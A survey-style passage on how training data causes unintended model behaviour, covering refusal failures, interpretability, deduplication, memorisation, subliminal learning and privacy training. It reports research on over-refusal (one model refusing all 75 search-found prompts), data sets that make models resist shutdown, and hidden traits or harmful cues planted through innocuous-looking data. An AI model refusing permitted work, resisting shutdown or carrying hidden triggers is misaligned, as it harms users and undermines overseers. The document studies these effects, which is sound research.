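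The search found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it could say that this was incorrect and then give 13 as the correct answer. The search also returned 75 prompts for unwarranted refusals, of which GPT-5.1 refused 100% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 1%. Because the search selects the worst prompts it can find, these percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rates only slightly, so the failures depended little on exact phrasing.

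Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose fine-tuning data is public. It sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal words. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding data set. When they put mathematics questions into the typesetting language LaTeX without changing their meaning, the model's use of a software library it could not run rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell. They also gave logic questions the layout of the data-extraction exercises the model was trained on. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while a model trained on other data hardly changed.

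Retraining gave the strongest evidence. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and its training data contained about 250 examples of rejecting false claims phrased the same way, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true inventions, rejected true claims less often.

### Looking inside the network

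A linear probe can test whether the vectors for "France" and "Brazil" encode how common the names are. Someone has to choose the property first, however. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that looks for features without being told what they are. It converts a vector h into a longer list f, and then reconstructs h from it:

f = ReLU(A h + b)

h ≈ D f + c

Training adjusts A, b, D and c so that the reconstruction is accurate while only a few entries of f are nonzero. Each entry then stands for one feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the network. Researchers or a language model name each feature from the texts that activate it most. This method takes more computation than training a probe because it requires running the network over a large sample of text and training the autoencoder on the resulting activations.

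Researchers can see what fine-tuning changed by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and listing the features whose activity rose most. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) did this with small models deliberately trained to have quirks, one of which concerned Italian food. How easily interpretability methods could reveal a quirk depended strongly on how the model had been trained to have it. Finding one implanted quirk is therefore weak evidence that a method would find a quirk that a model learned by accident.

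Biderman and colleagues point out another weakness: autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

In the running example, an autoencoder might have a feature that responds to famous names. As with a probe, researchers would still have to check that the model uses the feature. They could strengthen it on "Brazil" and see whether the answer changes. They would also need a control, such as strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

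Examining the network can also make attribution more precise. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures how much a training example affects any chosen quantity, such as the activity of an internal concept instead of the loss on a test text. Sindlinger and colleagues report that using a concept's activity identified examples of the wanted trait more directly, while using the loss picked up texts about other things mentioned in the test question.

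### Missing guesses and missing data

Counts, group comparisons, regressions and probes require a guess about which signal the model has learned. SURF requires only a description of the bad behaviour. An autoencoder requires no guess, but a person or a model must still recognise an odd feature as a problem among thousands of others.

Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot use corpus search or attribution. Murray and colleagues showed that Claude and GPT models misbehaved, but could trace the causes only in Tülu 3. Extraction and membership tests can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular text, and Merullo and colleagues' method gives a rough estimate of how often a name occurred. None of these methods would show that 85% of the uses of a word came from one data set.

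### Predicting side effects before training

Developers can forecast a model's training loss quite accurately, but Biderman and colleagues note that developers rarely forecast its behaviour. Several studies from 2026 try to predict behaviour from the training data alone, which would let developers find a problem before paying for the training run.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied a sparse autoencoder to Dolci, a public data set of paired responses in which one is preferred. For each group of related features, they measured how much more often it was active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They then compared pairs on one topic with all other pairs:

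predicted change = average difference within the topic − average difference elsewhere

The subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer overall and so activate more features of every kind. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the data and measured how its responses changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in these changes when the researchers started from features of the responses, and 58% when they started from particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data.

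The method also indicated that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after training. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the method can predict behaviour, because the same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements, and the test prompts also came from Dolci. The safety test is better evidence because it does not depend on the autoencoder, but it covers only one behaviour.

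In Wang, Xu and colleagues' *From Data to Behavior* (2026), the researchers simulated training instead. They ran the untrained-on model over the new data, averaged its vectors at the last token of each example, and added a multiple of this average to the model's vectors while asking it test questions:

h → h + α × (average vector of the new data)

The data came from earlier work on hidden preferences. Each dataset was meant to make a model favour a target, such as pandas, without any visible reference to it. Neither keyword searches nor a language model that read the data predicted these preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite.

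| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the method evidently misses changes that come from fine-tuning in general. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning. But the researchers reported the best result from a range of values for α, and a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome would need another way to choose α.

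Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of prediction in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They produced 6,575 small fine-tuning sets that each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. Many of the sets looked like ordinary training data. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but training on it made the model apologise repeatedly when criticised.

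Twenty-one machine learning researchers read examples from some of these sets and guessed which behaviour would follow. They named a behaviour that the data did cause in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same sets. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets caused several behaviours. Since 67% of the sets in the study caused resistance to shutdown, giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, better than the researchers. It was also the model's usual answer when it missed the intended behaviour. This answer does not fully explain the model's advantage, because the model also named the intended behaviour in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

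Ye and colleagues had selected the sets by their effect on a model with 1.7 billion weights. When they trained five other models on these sets, 72% of the sets had the same side effect in all five, which suggests that most of these effects depend more on the data than on the model. The share was 53% for sets whose effects had not been predicted by any of the language models used to test them. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers fine-tuned the same model again, so even a perfect reading of the data could not predict every outcome.

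## Suppressing unintended signals by changing the data

Developers who find or expect an unintended signal in a model can change the training data and retrain. They can remove text, change how much each example counts, or write new examples. Removing repeated text is the best-tested of these changes, and it targets the main cause of verbatim memorisation.

### Finding and removing repeated text

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, lists several kinds of copies: identical documents, documents that differ only in a header or footer, and otherwise distinct documents that share a block of boilerplate. No single method finds all of these, so many developers combine two. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues built a version of each method for *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021).

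The exact-substring method sorts all the suffixes of the text, as Infini-gram's search index does. This puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other, so one pass through the list finds every repetition. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Lee and colleagues removed repeated stretches of 50 tokens or more.

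The near-duplicate method compares whole documents. It treats each one as a set of five-token sequences, and measures the overlap s as the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a technique called MinHash gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers. Any one of these numbers matches between two documents with probability s. The method splits the signature into 450 groups of 20 and picks out a pair if all 20 numbers match in at least one group:

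P(pair picked out) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This probability is 0.04% for an overlap of 0.5, 30% for 0.7 and 99.5% for 0.8, so the cutoff is fairly sharp. A slower comparison then checks each pair. The method catches pages such as flight advertisements that differ only in cities and dates, where the differences may be too close together to leave 50 identical tokens in a row.

C4, one of the collections Lee and colleagues cleaned, had already gone through a simpler deduplication but still contained a 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted how many tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

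| Training data | Share of C4 flagged as duplicate | Copied tokens, one pass | Copied tokens, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | – | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 3.0% of documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated stretches removed | 7.2% of tokens | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The cleaned models predicted text from other sources about as well as the original model or better, so the reduction did not worsen anything the researchers measured.

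*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) helps to explain why the fall was so large. On average, models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the rate follows a power law, it grows as the cube of the number of copies, and halving the number of copies would cut it by a factor of eight. Kandpal and colleagues also found that deduplication reduced the number of copied passages about twentyfold, but they tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so this second measurement does not independently confirm the first.

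Deduplication is now routine. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers removed about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates before looking for near-duplicates. Starting from single copies also let them choose which sources to repeat, rather than keep whatever repetition the web contained. Deduplication methods make mistakes, however. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) used substring matching for long documents because a near-duplicate method that largely ignored word order had matched some that were not really copies.

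### Copies that remain

The cleaned models in Lee and colleagues' experiment still reproduced a passage more often if the original data had contained duplicates of it. One likely reason is that partial copies survived the cleaning. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much partial copies contribute to memorization. They wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, planted them in public-domain books, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model on those books. They then used a membership test to try to distinguish the planted passages from 100 similar ones that were not in the model's training data.

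| Planted in the books | AUROC of the membership test |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

Altered versions with four tokens replaced had about nine-tenths of the effect of exact copies (0.28 versus 0.31). If the replacements are evenly spaced, two versions rarely share 50 tokens in a row, so the exact-substring method would leave them in the data. Such near copies are common in the Pile, where almost 30% of repeated sequences also had a version that differed by four tokens or fewer. A membership test can detect that a model was trained on a text even when the model cannot reproduce it, so these results do not show how much text an outsider could extract.

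Some repetition involves no shared wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient of the loss on each of 1,000 web documents with the gradient on its translation. In small models, the two were often no more alike than the gradients for two unrelated English documents. In more capable models they were clearly more alike, so training on the translation changes the weights in much the same way as training on the original again.

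Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. If n documents express K different meanings, and ρ is the similarity between the slopes of two versions of one meaning, then the documents are worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. Ten million documents with one million meanings are worth about 5 million if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5. The same corpus therefore becomes more repetitive as models improve.

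They did not measure verbatim memorisation, and a translation cannot teach a model the exact wording of the original, though it can reinforce the content. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies, the models could still supply the personal details. Deduplication therefore does much more to stop a model from memorising a text's wording than to stop it from learning the facts in the text.

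### Filtering out personal and unwanted text

Deduplication does not remove a password that appears only once in the data. Removing it requires a filter that recognises private text. A filter based on patterns can find items with a standard form, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, but it will miss a private fact in an ordinary sentence, such as the name of somebody's cat. Even an accurate filter leaves many private items in a large corpus. If it catches 99% of 10 million phone numbers, 100,000 remain.

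Broader filters make a model lose more knowledge, as the deletion experiment on long-tail facts showed. Deduplication may also cause a small loss. Lee and colleagues point out that the repeated part of a text is sometimes its attribution, so a model trained on deduplicated data could learn the content without the source. They did not test how often this happens.

Filters usually judge each example separately, so they can miss a group of examples that are harmless individually but harmful together. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described fine-tuning a model on 90 innocuous answers about topics like favourite music and soup. Each answer was true of many people, but only Adolf Hitler fitted all of them. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, which it had learned in pretraining, as the fine-tuning data contained no politics.

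Adding good data does not reliably dilute such an effect. Evans's team also trained a model on a mix of normal recipes without seafood and seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model learned to treat the sea as a cue for harmful answers. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

### Changing the proportions

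Filtering also does little about a correlation present throughout a data set. Suppose a spurious feature matches the label in 9,500 of 10,000 examples and conflicts with it in 500. Subsampling discards 9,000 of the matching examples, which makes the two groups equal but removes 90% of the data. Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies the loss on each conflicting one by 19. A third option is to write counterfactual examples by changing one feature of an existing text along with its label, for instance turning "a gripping plot" into "a dull plot" and changing the label from favourable to unfavourable.

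The proportions of the training data clearly affect what models learn. Evening out how often countries appeared in the training text almost removed small models' preference for the more familiar name, and choosing documents by their vocabulary raised test scores. It is harder to decide which proportions are right.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard. A competent reader never judges a film review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word may be negated or sarcastic. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label. For two labels, that means

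P(label | word) = 0.5

for every word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and regard every departure from it as spurious.

People who write examples will depart from it, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show by how much. Suppose that whenever a writer thinks of an unfavourable review containing "amazing", they discard it with probability r and think of another example. The word then accompanies the favourable label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 67% if r is 0.5. To detect such a bias, they compare the share p̂ observed in n occurrences with the expected share p₀:

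z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

When a word accompanies one of two labels 55% of the time, its z-score rises from 1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, to 10 after 10,000, which is too high to be chance. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore strengthens the evidence of bias but doesn't reduce it.

In SNLI, this test flagged many more words than earlier work based on PMI, including "for" and "to", which appeared slightly too often with the neutral label. To see whether a classifier had learned such weak correlations, the researchers gave it single words alone. The classifier gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. Classifiers don't normally receive single words, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

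Counterfactual examples can remove these correlations if the edits change the label about half of the time. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing a certain word are favourable, and the editors leave that word alone. If every edit reverses the verdict, 80% of the edited reviews containing the word are unfavourable, which is just as uneven. If half of the edits reverse it, the share is 50%. Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label 43% of the time for the typical word, and almost all the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were as uneven as the originals.

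If the training data combined the originals and the edits, the words that the editors left alone would appear equally often with each verdict, but "gripping" and "dull" would still predict the verdict.

### Whether every such correlation should go

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue when the only goal is to sort real reviews. Their objection applies when the goal is to build or test a model that understands how people express opinions.

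Even then, the standard may be too strict. In a collection of reviews that say only "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad", the word "good" does not predict the verdict if half of the reviews contain "not". If a tenth of them do, "good" goes with a favourable verdict 90% of the time. The correlation depends only on how often people use negation, because the meaning of "good" and the rule for combining it with "not" are the same in both cases. Jacob Eisenstein argued along these lines in 2022 that nearly every word will correlate with some label, so researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a threat. In the same year, Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky added that a perfectly balanced data set could lose common sense and world knowledge that a model needs.

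The strict standard therefore makes more sense for a test of language understanding than for a general model's training data. Ordinary word associations alone shouldn't be enough to pass such a test, but they help a model in use as long as it can override them.

### Models trained on reweighted data

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*) tried to bring data closer to Gardner and colleagues' standard by reweighting the examples. Their algorithm searched for weights that would give every label the same total weight among the examples containing a given word, for each of several thousand words. This can require extreme weights. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples, so balancing that word alone would mean giving each of the 13 about 364 times the weight of a contradiction.

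The algorithm failed on MultiNLI, which was already fairly balanced, but worked on SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same). The table shows the average gap between a label's actual share and the share expected without any correlation, for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words.

| Data set | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
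|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words made the word pairs less balanced in every case.

Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word had its usual label and examples where it had an unusual one. For SNLI and QQP, RoBERTa was still more accurate on the usual labels, by a margin that chance would produce at most about once in 80,000 trials. For QNLI, they no longer found clear evidence of a difference. Networks trained from random weights on the reweighted data showed this bias on all three data sets, so pretraining cannot be its only source.

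One possible explanation is that a network could recover the old correlation through the word pairs. Another is a lack of variety, since there are only 13 unusual examples of "nobody", however much weight they receive. A lack of variety would also explain why BERT improved so much on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples to its training data.

The study does not show how much reweighting reduced the bias, because the statistical test measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder or more often mislabelled, which would lower even an unbiased model's accuracy on them.

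### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering and rebalancing both require somebody to recognise the unwanted signal in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered a case in 2025 where the data looks meaningless, and called it subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). The basic experiment has five steps:

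1. Give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using 10,000 lists for each animal. When the lists came from a teacher that loved wolves, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues obtained the effect with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

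This can happen in a model with just two weights, both starting at zero. Suppose its score for a number is w₁ + 0.5w₂ and its score for "owl" is w₂. Training the teacher to give "owl" a higher score raises w₂ to 1, which also raises the number's score to 0.5. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to match the teacher's score for the number. Gradient descent moves its weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and they stop at 0.4 and 0.2. The student's score for "owl" has therefore risen to 0.2, although "owl" never appeared in its training data. If the student were a different model, whose score for the number was w₁ − 0.5w₂, matching the same teacher would move its weights to 0.4 and −0.2, and its score for "owl" would fall to −0.2.

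The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small change that the trait made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs on the number lists with respect to the weights. With a squared loss, the first step of a student that starts from the same weights is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher on this step, whatever the training data are about. If the student starts from other weights, two different matrices replace J, and the overlap can be negative.

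The proof covers only one step taken close to the shared starting point, so it does not guarantee that later steps go the same way (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026). Kitkana and Arora tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using a small image network with ten outputs for the digits and three that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

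The student's updates had a positive cosine with the direction that improves digit recognition on 78% of steps, though the average cosine was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence for the gradient explanation in that network. The method is not yet a practical defence, because it requires knowing the trait in advance.

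### What carries the trait

Several groups have looked for the signal in the numbers. One early proposal was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one also raises the other. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer persists without the entangled tokens. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced transfer to a small set of divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving those tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect.

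To find out what the student learns from these tokens, Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that the instruction to love an animal makes to the model's internal vectors. When they removed this direction from the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Students trained on ordinary teacher data shifted their own vectors in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference. The method also helps predict which preferences will fail to transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the animal's direction to the original model's vectors did not make the model prefer that animal, and none of these four preferences reached the student.

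Word frequency alone can carry part of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order, yet they retained 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models. They retained only 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion weights, so the order and context of the numbers must matter more in those models.

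### When the transfer fails

The effect depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues trained LoRA adapters instead of the model's own weights, and transfer was strongest for medium-sized adapters. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training did so 12.9% of the time without it.

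Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found it only with small adapters. However, Tang and colleagues produced it by using plain gradient descent to train all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it may be what makes the effect strong in larger models.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They trained students with many settings and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher.

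| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is far above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, though it is usually small without one. Cloud and colleagues' failed attempts to transfer traits between models had suggested that a shared starting point was essential.

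Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which this happened when the teacher answered a wide range of questions. Strict filtering of text also failed to stop the transfer in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased existing passages. Students with the same base model as the teacher became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the passages were unrelated to dolphins, and 18 points more likely when the passages contradicted the preference.

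That study suggests tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The student also needs testing, both for the teacher's known trait and for others, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

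## Suppressing unintended signals by changing the training or the finished model

Developers can't always remove an unwanted signal from the training data. They may not recognise it, as with subliminal learning, or they may need the text that carries it. In either case, they can keep the data and change how the network learns from it, or correct the finished network.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

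A model recites a passage by predicting each token from the ones before it, so one wrong token can break the chain. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, make such breaks likely. Their goldfish loss ignores a fixed selection of tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) Σ_i G_i log p(token i | earlier tokens)

G_i is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess at those positions when reproducing the passage.

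A model that gives every token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999 will reproduce 256 tokens in 77% of attempts. If it has to guess a third of the tokens, and each guess is right 95% of the time, it will succeed in only about 1% of attempts. It would still reproduce 16 tokens in 75% of attempts, so the method is much less effective against short phrases.

Training must omit the same tokens from the loss every time the passage appears, because with a new random selection each time, the model would eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether to omit the next one. An edit to those 13 tokens can change the result, so a near-duplicate may teach the model the missing token. Using fewer preceding tokens would make the method less sensitive to edits but interfere with learning common phrases. With seven, a model might never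 learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and".

In a deliberately extreme test, researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them word for word, and with the goldfish loss at k = 4 it memorised none. They also trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia documents repeated 50 times. At k = 3 or 4, the models reproduced little more of those documents than a model that had never seen them. Benchmark scores barely changed, but at k = 4 a model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion.

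The method is less effective at hiding whether a text was in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a membership test based on the loss detected more than 95% of training documents after ordinary training and fewer than 10% at k = 3 or 4. A stronger test that also used each text's compressibility still detected more than 60%.

*Apertus* used the goldfish loss to pretrain models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, omitting only 2% of tokens from the loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested that rate on models with up to 8 billion weights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the largest model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most book passages after 128 exposures, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The test used 500-token continuations, which almost always include an omitted token. At a 2% rate, about 36% of 50-token stretches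 include none, so short extracts have less protection.

### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any single training example can affect the model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

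With ε at 2 and a negligible δ, one training example can make an outcome, such as the model completing somebody's phone number, at most about 7.4 times as likely.

The usual way to achieve this changes each training step:

1. Calculate the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, separately for each example.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the total.
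4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The second step limits what an example can contribute, and the third hides that contribution. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that a Google team pretrained entirely in this way. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team used a σ of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch.

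The batches have to be this large to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. The noise in each averaged update has a total length of about 0.04C across a billion weights. With 1,000 sequences per batch, it would be about 19C, while the averaged gradient can be no longer than C. Over 100,000 steps, the team's training run processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the data set.

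The model answered 11% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. It scored 52% on easy science questions, and Gemma scored 71%. Gemma 3's newer design and training may account for some of the gap. The team compare their model's overall performance to GPT-2's, from about five years earlier. Feldman's argument about rare examples suggests that general knowledge suffered so much because this kind of training prevents a model from learning facts that appear in only one sequence.

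The team tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. But the guarantee covers only one sequence, and their data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the limit rises from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. Differential privacy therefore protects rare text best, while the goldfish loss can also handle text that appears many times. Neither stops a model from learning word frequencies or common shortcuts, because these appear in so many examples.

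### Confining text to removable weights

Developers can also let a model memorise text, but only in weights that they later delete. In the simplest version, repeated passages update only a designated set of neurons, and all other text updates the rest. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that the other neurons learned nothing from the repeated text, which made the model worse in general. Those neurons also came to depend on the designated ones, so deleting the designated neurons did further damage.

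In their own method, all text trains a shared set of neurons, and each passage also has an ID that switches on its own selection of extra neurons, called sinks. Later text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons store about a passage, but the passage's sinks retain more of it because they are switched off for most other text. After training, developers delete all the sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on one and two billion tokens. Ordinary training gave repeated stories a much lower loss than unseen ones, and the new method closed at least half of that gap. The models predicted new stories about as well as or better than models trained on deduplicated data, so developers could still benefit from repeating useful text. However, they would have to recognise the copies of each passage. In smaller tests, the method still worked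 when 10% of repetitions had inconsistent IDs, but it worked poorly at 50%.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined a model's knowledge of biology to weights they could remove. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

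Unlabelled text on the subject also mostly updates the reserved weights, because those weights already handle it. In a smaller model with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training. In the Wikipedia model, the method removed more biology than filtering out the articles did, with a drawback equivalent to about 5% more computation. Shilov and colleagues measured success only by the loss, on models far smaller than current ones, so they did not show that the method removes a dangerous capability.

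### Giving more weight to the examples a shortcut gets wrong

In the Waterbirds photographs, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 training examples out of 4,795. A network could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Worst-group training, also called group DRO, minimises the highest loss of any group instead of the average:

objective = max over groups g of (average loss in g)

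If the loss is 2.0 in the smallest group and 0.1 in the others, the average loss is only about 0.12, but this objective is 2.0. In practice, training gradually gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Developers must know the group of every example. They must also keep the network from memorising the 56 photographs, which would lower the loss without teaching it to recognise other birds on unusual backgrounds.

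Developers without group labels can train one model, use its errors to find the examples where the shortcut fails, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. This depends on stopping the first model's training at the right time. In the earlier two-feature example with a 95% reliable shortcut, the model's errors at t = 1 are exactly the conflicting examples, but by t = 10 it makes no errors. The errors may also include mislabelled examples, and giving those more weight harms the second model.

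Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that methods of this kind still rely on a validation set with many minority examples to choose their settings. Even these methods therefore need some knowledge of the groups.

If developers know the shortcut itself, they can train a model that uses nothing else, such as a classifier that reads only the hypothesis in natural language inference. They then freeze this biased model and train the main one to account for what it leaves unexplained:

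p(label) ∝ p_biased(label) × p_main(label)

Suppose a clue matches the label in 95% of examples, and the biased model always gives the label the clue suggests a probability of 0.95. Before the main model has learned anything, the combined prediction gives the correct label a probability that is 0.05 too low on each matching example and 0.95 too low on each conflicting one. The matching examples push the main model towards the clue with a total strength of 0.95 × 0.05, and the conflicting ones push it away with 0.05 × 0.95. These cancel, so the main model learns only from other features. Developers then use the main model alone, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary data, where the clue still works. The main model may also fail to learn useful features that the biased model had already captured.

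These three methods suit classifiers with a few labels and known groups. A general language model handles many tasks, each with its own possible shortcuts, so developers cannot easily define the groups.

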